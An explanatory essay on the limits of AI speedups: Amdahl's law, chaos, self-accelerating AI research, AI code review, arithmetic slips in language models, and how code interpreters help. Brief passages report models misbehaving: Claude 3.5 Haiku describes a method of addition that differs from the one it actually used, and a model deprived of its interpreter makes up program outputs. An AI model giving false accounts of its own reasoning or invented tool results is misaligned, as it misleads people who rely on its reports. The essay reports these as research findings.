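In research, the slow parts that remain are usually experiments, data collection, machine time and waiting for other people to make decisions. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the GPT-4 period, gives the examples of a customer support agent, who can go only as fast as the customer, and a skilled crane operator, who can go only as fast as the crane.

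Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but it often doesn't. Sotala reports John Gustafson's reply that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. The part that benefits from the processors grows, while the slow part stays about the same size. The biologists could likewise use their month of waiting to analyze far more data. They might also plan better experiments, and if that cut the waiting from a month to six days, the whole project would run about 50 times faster instead of ten.

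### What another digit buys

One simple procedure doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any digits before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the results are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, and the eighth is 0.8. Starting from 0.301, the eighth is 0.056. The initial difference of 0.001 doubled at every step, so after eight steps the results were far apart. Someone who measured the start as 0.3 when it was 0.301 would get the wrong answer even with perfect arithmetic.

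Systems in which small errors grow like this are chaotic. If errors double every *T* days, an initial error *e* grows to the largest tolerable error *E* after

T × log₂(E/e)

days. One more correct digit in the starting measurement makes *e* ten times smaller. That adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times to the forecast. The next digit adds the same again, though the instruments have to be ten times more precise each time.

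The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this effect in 1961, when he restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout. The computer stored six decimal places but printed only three. In *The Essence of Chaos* (1993), Lorenz recalls that the gap between the new run and the old one doubled about every four simulated days, and that the runs had lost all resemblance by some point in the second month. An error of 0.0001 takes about 13 doublings, or 53 days, to grow to 1, which fits his account. At that rate, one more correct digit would have kept the runs similar for about 13 more days.

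Real weather is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Each extra digit of precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit forecasts to roughly two weeks, however good the measurements. Faster computers can't supply missing measurements, but they have still improved forecasts a great deal. They allow more detailed models, and forecasters can run a model many times from slightly different starting points to see how uncertain the result is.

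Chaos matters much less where errors grow slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today would grow about tenfold every 10 million years, reaching the distance from the Earth to the Sun after 100 million years. Each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by about 10 million years, and the error grows too slowly to matter for predicting next century's eclipses.

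Exact arithmetic can't repair a wrong model either. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier showed that Newton's theory of gravity, applied to the known planets, could not fully explain how Mercury's orbit slowly turns. The unexplained part is about 43 seconds of arc per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. More decimal places would not have removed the discrepancy, which Einstein explained in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. But precision can help expose a wrong model, since Le Verrier could detect such a small discrepancy only because he had calculated carefully.

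### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a farm or factory would produce with one more worker or machine. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking the same about intelligence, and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory might similarly gain little from more thinking.

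He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems that are chaotic or too complex, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks many of these limits are strict at first but loosen as the system finds ways around them. It could, for example, invent laboratory methods that need fewer experiments on living animals.

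Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He has in mind millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if waiting that the AI can't shorten takes up no more than a tenth of the time biology takes now.

One of his reasons for optimism is CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way. A faster thinker might have had the idea much sooner, but biologists also needed experiments, and none showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. We therefore can't tell from this example how much of the delay came from slow thinking.

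*Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves open how productive a superintelligent system would be at AI research. It might be three times as productive as people or a thousand times. The gain would be nearer three if each advance depends on routine work that has to come first, and nearer a thousand if people keep missing discoveries they could have made from existing data. Astronomers knew of a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for 56 years before anyone explained it, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

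### Would fast AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so their experiments have to wait for computer chips rather than for cells to grow. Some people think this would hold back fast AIs doing the same research, because the experiments use so much computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

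Better algorithms may also need more computing to have their full effect. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that better algorithms made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, a model's capability equals its training computing, *T*, multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, *A*, but any quality above *T* has no effect. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100.

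People who expect a weaker limit reply that good researchers learn more from each experiment. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model matched the human specialists with less than half the experimental computing. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing that many experiments need. The pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number of chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods and find them.

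Measurements haven't settled the dispute. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of research labor and computing to try to estimate how well extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both.

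The disagreement is mostly about how far better choices can stretch a computing budget, since even a very good researcher has to run some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used small tasks, so their result doesn't show whether a hundredfold gain is possible on large ones.

### Code that people have to check

Programming offers a chance to see what happens when one part of a job suddenly gets much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The executive measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before they go into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

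The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The later pull requests were larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when to start using AI, and other things changed at the company too. To account for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Using another method, they estimated an average effect of only 14%, though that average includes the early months, when developers gained less.

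Checking did not keep up as the company's pull requests tripled, because the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company turned to AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

If the company had insisted on the same human checking as before, reviewers would have held output back much more. It changed its process instead, so the slow step that limits the overall gain under Amdahl's law was partly a matter of policy. It is less clear whether the change was wise. Programmers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterward, which is reassuring, but the researchers had no data on hidden defects or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

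Academic reviewers may have a similar problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, says one author with AI can now produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects reviewing to end up automated too, but he offers no data for either claim.

### From code to finished software

A pull request still needs further work before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for supervised coding agents, 21 to 30 weeks after a programmer first used one.

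| Stage of the work | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases (published versions) | 20% |

The increase in lines of code probably overstates the extra work, since AI tools tend to write wordier code. But the gains keep shrinking at later stages. Demirer and colleagues report 180% more commits and 30% more releases across all the tools they studied. The 180% includes agents that work unsupervised, whose effect on releases the researchers couldn't measure. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the rise in releases.

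The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The gain from more code depends on how easily code can substitute for human effort. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if code can't substitute at all. They estimate it to be 0.25, and prove that whenever it is below one, even unlimited code raises the next stage's output by a limited amount. At 0.25, for example, if 1% more code would at first raise that output by 0.5%, unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

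Under Amdahl's law, a job runs twice as fast when half the work becomes instant, a larger gain than the model gives. The law assumes that a worker can start the slow half as soon as the fast half is done. The model instead keeps human effort at later stages fixed, so the time people save on writing code doesn't go into testing or releasing it. Firms could therefore recover part of the shortfall by reorganizing. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer similarly recommends smaller teams and moving people and money to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

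Reorganizing a firm would not necessarily bring it more users. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces and found that faster programming had not yet produced more software that people used. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

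### Does faster AI research speed itself up?

The speed explosion requires each gain in speed to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating in this way with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their model it can if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

1. How much algorithms improve, in percentage terms, for each 1% increase in research effort. The researchers put this at about 1, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have roughly tripled each year.
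2. How much research effort effectively rises when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.
3. How strongly better algorithms raise that score. The estimate is 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The second number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to speed up a company's research by about 15%.

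The researchers roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them about four times as productive, which matches a 9% gain compounded over 16 points. They would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

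The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their own work is only one part of research. But recent models seem to help more per point than earlier ones, so the current figure could be higher than the average. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

Progress also need not slow below the threshold, since companies keep adding staff and chips. *From Grind to Grasp (2026)* points out that improvements can arrive faster even while each one takes more work, as long as the work people and machines do each month grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

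If AI research did start to accelerate by itself, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. As that one gets cheaper, the other comes to account for nearly all of the cost, just as the part that can't be sped up comes to account for nearly all of the running time in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

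## Why do language models miscalculate, and what does running code repair?

A language model without tools can still get long calculations wrong, partly because it normally writes the leftmost digit of an answer first, before it has written down any carries. People add from right to left because carries move in that direction. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 44,444,444 + 55,555,555 is 99,999,999, but if either number were larger by one, the answer would be 100,000,000.

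Tokens make this harder because a model that treats 147 as one token doesn't receive the digits 1, 4 and 7 separately, and has to learn from examples how that token relates to others. Some models also split long numbers into groups of three digits counted from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. Digits that have to be added together may then be in different positions within their tokens.

The fixed number of layers also matters, because a model gets the same number of sequential steps to produce the first digit of the answer to a 20-digit multiplication as to 3 × 4. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing any reasoning, most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones.

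Models calculate much more accurately when they can write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested the same models with little or no reasoning and with as much as their settings allowed. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
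| GPT-5 | 77% → 98% | 14% → 98% | 7% → 91% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 75% → 92% | 20% → 64% | 16% → 54% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64% → 92% | 18% → 64% | 16% → 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% → 91% | 21% → 42% | 22% → 48% |

In a test of 2025 models, even GPT-5 with maximal reasoning got 34% of standard deviations right. Calculating a standard deviation combines many additions and multiplications with a square root.

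### How one model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model from parts called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others.

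The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One was approximate, and combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, and worked like a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model reached the right answer without carrying a digit.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

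The same 6-and-9 feature was active in places that don't look like sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the calculation rather than merely being active during it.

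Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. But if other models calculate in a similar way, that would help explain why the wrong products from small models in Bolton, Tilaye and Day's test were so often close to the right ones. An estimate can supply the first digits of a long answer and a memorized table can supply the last, but the middle digits have to be found some other way.

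### Scratch paper

A chain of thought works as scratch paper only if the model writes down enough intermediate results. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small six-layer model that learned to split numbers into parts before multiplying them. For 983 × 43, it wrote 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3, and correctly multiplied 900 by 40 to get 36,000. It could also add two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add all the partial products, up to nine, in one step, and it got no multi-digit multiplications right. A running total would have turned this step into a series of two-number additions, which the model could do.

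Each written step also adds a chance of error, and errors compound for a model as they do for a person. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this on tasks where the prompt spelled out the procedure. In one, the model had to choose numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two adjacent numbers. As the list got longer, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors were accumulating.

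"Random" here means only hard to predict. According to research summarized in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, small changes to the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when a model always picks its most likely token. Such a model would repeat the same mistake every time someone asked it the same question.

### A puzzle with a thousand moves

In June 2025, researchers argued over whether failures on long tasks are slips of this kind or failures of reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which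 is seven for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other three puzzles involve swapping two groups of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river with rules about who may be left together, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle once it was large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Two other results seemed to point to something worse than slips. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although most of their token allowance remained. They also did no better when the prompt gave them a procedure for solving the puzzle, even though following a procedure should take less work than finding one.

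In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so an answer limited to 64,000 tokens can fit the solution for 12 disks but not 13. The river puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution with a boat that held three, yet models scored zero for not solving them. When Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

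The limit on length can't explain failures at eight disks, where the whole answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this but suggests that models cut long answers short anyway, and cites one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is a strong reply, because a model that merely stopped early would have made no wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped the unsolvable river puzzles, but models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

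The two sides disagree most about the program. Shojaee and colleagues say that allowing code would show nothing about reasoning, because solutions to these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. A model could indeed have memorized the Tower of Hanoi program, a standard exercise for programming students. But a model that can write the program has the procedure, whether it worked it out or remembered it. It lacked the ability to carry out the procedure by hand for hundreds of moves, as most people would if they couldn't look at the disks.

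*A model of errors in transformers* supports this reading for the Tower of Hanoi. The paper numbered ten disks in a random order, so that memorized move lists would not help, and asked for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the requested part grew longer, again following the curve expected from accumulating errors. Such a collapse can look sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time.

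Accumulating slips don't explain every failure. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, so its error rate varied with the puzzle's size. On the river puzzle it went wrong after about four moves, which is too soon to blame on rare slips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river puzzles, so the model may never have learned how to solve them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in newer tests, too, models often got further on the Tower of Hanoi, where each size repeats the pattern of the one before, than on puzzles with no such pattern. They eventually lost track on the Tower of Hanoi as well, and made illegal moves or referred to pieces that didn't exist.

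### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a code interpreter. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no special training in long reasoning. Each request covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program then included that position in the next request.

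The program collected at least three answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, a system that accepted the first answer for each move would have practically no chance of a perfect run. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move. But each request has to cover only a few moves. If it covered many, two answers would rarely match in full, and the expected amount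 of computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per request.

The errors weren't entirely independent. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten answers over 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter answers.

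So reliability can come from redundancy as well as from a calculator, as it did for the clerk who repeated every step. Redundancy was inefficient here, since the system made more than three million requests to produce a list that a program of a few lines could print in seconds. The system also relied on ordinary software to keep track of the positions and count the votes exactly.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves themselves. They distinguish execution from insight, and they tested mainly execution. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models divide up the work of multiplying large numbers, and they report promising results. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into steps small enough for this method to work.

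### Rebuilding a formula one term at a time

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested newer models with and without code on randomly generated puzzles that the models are very unlikely to have seen. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the problems in a model's training data.

Each puzzle has a hidden logical formula made of many terms. Each term combines its own switch with three of 12 shared variables, and is true when all four are on. The formula gives 1 if an odd number of terms are true, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first terms of the formula, the number of which is called the depth, and 32 examples that each list which switches and variables are on and what the formula gives. It must name the three variables in the next term. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess is right less than 0.5%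 of the time.

In every example, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. Suppose two terms are already known, one with variables 2, 5 and 7 and the other with 1, 4 and 8. In one example, both their switches are on, every variable except 4 and 9 is on, and the formula gives 0. The first term is true, and the second is false because variable 4 is off. A result of 0 means an even number of terms are true, so the next term must be true too. All three of its variables must then be on, which rules out 4 and 9. Other examples rule out more variables in the same way.

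The model can't skip the known terms. They are random, so they don't help predict the next one, but without them the results in the examples look almost like coin tosses. In the researchers' simulations, solvers missing part of the information failed from depth 31 onward, while one that used all of it kept succeeding.

The model always receives the correct earlier terms, so a mistake about one term can't affect the next. Greater depth makes the calculation for each answer longer. About half of the earlier switches are on in each example, so a solver that uses all 32 examples has to check roughly 240 terms at depth 15, 2,000 at depth 127 and 4,100 at depth 255.

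Koplow and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 these puzzles at a high reasoning setting. The table shows how many the models got right.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol without tools | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

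Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Counting those as failures lowers its score to 88%, still far above 1%. The researchers tested nothing between depths 15 and 127, so the results don't show where the collapse began.

Four small Qwen models failed much sooner. Without code, even the best of them was close to guessing by depth 31. With code, the largest one trained to reason was nearly perfect at much greater depths.

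Writing a program might help a model even if the program is never run, by prompting the model to think more clearly or giving it a chance to revise. Koplow and colleagues tested this with the two small Qwen models trained to reason. After a model had solved a step at depth 31 with code, they left the program and its output in view, turned off execution and gave the model new examples for the next step. The model could make one prediction and then revise it three times. Over 500 trials, the smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% to 0% and the larger one's stayed at 0.4%, no better than guessing. Having a correct program therefore didn't help these models unless a computer ran it. The researchers didn't repeat the test with Sol or Opus, which might have been able to follow a program by hand for longer.

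Seeing a program's output also helped the models correct the program. At depth 127, the larger of the two models often needed to run only one program, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and revising. At depth 31, using code increased the small models' token use by at most about 35%, and some used fewer tokens because they no longer wrote out the calculation.

### One right next step

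An artificial task makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. On an ordinary problem, a model might fail because it lacks a fact, misreads the question or picks a bad approach. Here the prompt contains everything the model needs, there is exactly one right answer, and the researchers can make the calculation longer without otherwise changing what kind of calculation it is. Both models could also write a working program. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can fail at a calculation just because it is long, and that running code can fix this.

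It is weaker evidence about reasoning on unfamiliar problems, although Koplow and colleagues describe it as evidence of that. The answers are new, but the method isn't especially new. It consists of working out what the known terms contribute, removing that, and seeing which variables fit what is left. The interpreter carried out the method, but the model had to supply it. A model with no method would have nothing useful to run, unless there were few enough possibilities to try them all. In the river puzzle with three pairs, for example, six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks. That gives only 128 arrangements, so a short program could search them all and find the crossing that the models missed.

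The scores also don't show how the models failed without tools. They may have made an error somewhere in 2,000 checks, or they may have skipped most of the checks, as Lawsen suspected of models on the Tower of Hanoi. If so, a model that wrote out every check and took the majority answer from repeated attempts at each one might do well without an interpreter, though it would use much more compute.

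Most real problems have more than one acceptable next step. A mathematician who gets stuck can try another route, settle for an estimate, or notice that two results conflict and go back. It may therefore be possible to recover in a real problem from a slip that would cause failure in this test. Koplow and colleagues expect both the depth at which models fail and the tools that would help to differ from task to task.

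## Does a code interpreter widen what a model can solve?

In Koplow and colleagues' puzzles, models that knew a method but couldn't carry it out for thousands of steps succeeded when they were given a code interpreter. This could mean that the tool prevents slips, so that a model more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. It could also mean that the tool lets a model solve problems it could never solve without it.

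An ordinary test score doesn't show whether an interpreter lets a model solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose an interpreter raises a model's score from 50% to 70%. The model's chance of solving each problem may have risen from 50% to 70%. Or it may have solved half of the problems every time and the rest never, and now solve 70% of them every time.

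### Solved at least once

Researchers try to separate the two claims by giving a model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they have the model attempt each problem at least k times, count the correct attempts, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one. A problem with two correct answers in 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.8% and a pass@128 of 75%.

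If an interpreter only prevents occasional slips, its advantage should fade as the number of attempts, k, grows, because a model without one will eventually solve a problem without slipping. An advantage that persists over hundreds of attempts suggests that the interpreter lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve without it.

The test can't distinguish slips from inability when calculations are long. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong, 256 attempts at a 400-step calculation would almost certainly include a success, but 256 attempts at a 1,000-step calculation would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Pass@256 would nearly always count the longer problem as unsolvable, even though the model can do every step. In practice the model can't solve it, so preventing slips in long enough calculations is effectively the same as making new problems solvable.

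Guessing can also raise a pass@k score. Answers on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 23% of the time.

### Two theorems

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives two proofs that a tool widens what a language model can do. Both compare a model that has a tool with the same model without one. The model with the tool can do everything the other can, because it can ignore the tool. That is the easy half of each proof, and the other half has to show that the tool lets the model do something it couldn't do without it.

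The first theorem treats a solution as within reach if the model produces it with at least some minimum probability, say one in a million. A minimum is necessary because language models give almost any text some tiny chance of appearing. Now suppose that a problem requires the value of a random function, which assigns each input a string of m random bits and always returns the same string for the same input. A model that can call the function gets the string at once. A model that can't has to guess, so

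chance without the tool = chance with the tool × 2⁻ᵐ

At 20 bits, the guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 256 bits, it practically never succeeds.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on reasoning. No amount of thinking would reveal the value of a random function, so the theorem shows only that a tool can supply missing information. A telephone directory would do the same for someone who needed a stranger's number. An ordinary Python interpreter couldn't compute the function either, unless somebody had stored its values in advance. Lin and Xu describe the function as an idealized version of cryptographic scrambling functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure that Turing's clerk could follow on paper.

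The second theorem assumes a limit on the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's writing and what passes to and from the tool. Writing a program that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens, while narrating the same checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million. Whatever the limit, some problems are big enough that the program fits within it but the narration doesn't.

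This is much closer to what an interpreter does for a model. However, the theorem is about methods, and a model that loses one method may still solve the problem with another. Adding up the whole numbers to 10 million one at a time would exceed any realistic limit, but Gauss's pairing gives the total in one line. To show that a problem is out of reach without the tool, you would also have to show that it has no short solution. Computer scientists believe that some problems, such as finding a distant row of Rule 110, have no short solution, but they can't prove it.

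The theorem also doesn't account for the interpreter's running time. A program that checks every row of a truth table for 100 statements is as short as one that checks ten, so it is feasible by the theorem's measure, although no computer could finish running it. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a single command that solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the million coefficients alone would exceed most models' limits if they had to pass through the prompt. The short program therefore helps only if the numbers are in a file or follow a rule.

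Token counts are a poor measure of time, even for the model's own share of the work. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that when a model pauses for a tool, the server may discard its stored work on the text so far and have to process it all again. Long tool outputs also slow down every later token. In their test with DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of tokens written had a correlation of −0.38 with running time, while a measure that allowed for both effects had a correlation of 0.93. The p-value they report for the −0.38 correlation fits about 11 data points instead of the stated 100, so the negative sign may be due to chance.

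### A test on 512 hard problems

Lin and Xu also ran an experiment in which they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems while it could run Python, rewarding it for correct answers. They then gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems and compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text alone.

| Attempts allowed | With Python | Text only | Difference in points |
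|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 15.4 |
| 8 | 68.7% | 51.5% | 17.2 |
| 64 | 78.0% | 62.7% | 15.3 |
| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% | 13.7 |

The model with Python solved as many problems in eight attempts as the model without it did in 256. The gap hardly narrowed with more attempts, which suggests that the interpreter did more than prevent occasional slips. At 256 attempts, 79 problems (15.4%) were solved only with Python and nine (1.8%) only without it.

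Some of those 79 may have been solvable in text alone. The text-only score was still rising, by 2.6 points for the last doubling of attempts, so the model would have solved a few more with further attempts.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the tool with that of the extra training, because the text-only results come from the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu partly address this by citing earlier work by Yue and colleagues, who found that training of this kind in text alone improves a model's first attempt but doesn't usually raise its score over hundreds of attempts. If that holds here, training alone wouldn't explain the gap at 256 attempts.

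The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer may also distort the results, because it hurts whichever model needs more room. It could seriously handicap text-only reasoning on hard problems. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 80,000 tokens, and two related Qwen3 models that reasoned almost entirely in text averaged about 15,000 and 17,000 tokens on one hard test.

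Lin and Xu give the most weight to another result, which they argue shows that the interpreter is more than a calculator. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm). Python helped most on problems rated 4 or above, but on those rated 2.5 or below, the model with Python still led the model without it by about nine points at 256 attempts.

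Only Gemini rated the problems, so some of these may have suited computation better than their ratings indicate. The researchers also used only problems whose final answers a program could grade. Even when a problem calls for an abstract proof, a model may be able to find the answer by trying numerical examples. The nine points could therefore be evidence that Python helps models find answers to abstract problems, but not that it helps with the abstract reasoning.

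### The same model with the tool on and off

A cleaner experiment would keep the model the same and change only whether it has an interpreter. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had not trained to use tools. They told it in the prompt that it could write Python and would see the output. On four sets of competition problems, when allowed many attempts, it solved many more problems with Python than in text alone. Extra training therefore can't explain the whole advantage of having an interpreter. The model even overtook a version they had trained to use code, perhaps because training makes a model's attempts more alike.

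Switching off the tool can be unfair in the other direction. When Bai and colleagues took the interpreter away from their trained model, its performance dropped sharply because it had learned to depend on running code. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in a model they trained only on examples that used Python. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition problems, fell from 54% to 34%. It kept writing programs it couldn't run, made up their outputs, and often ran out of tokens.

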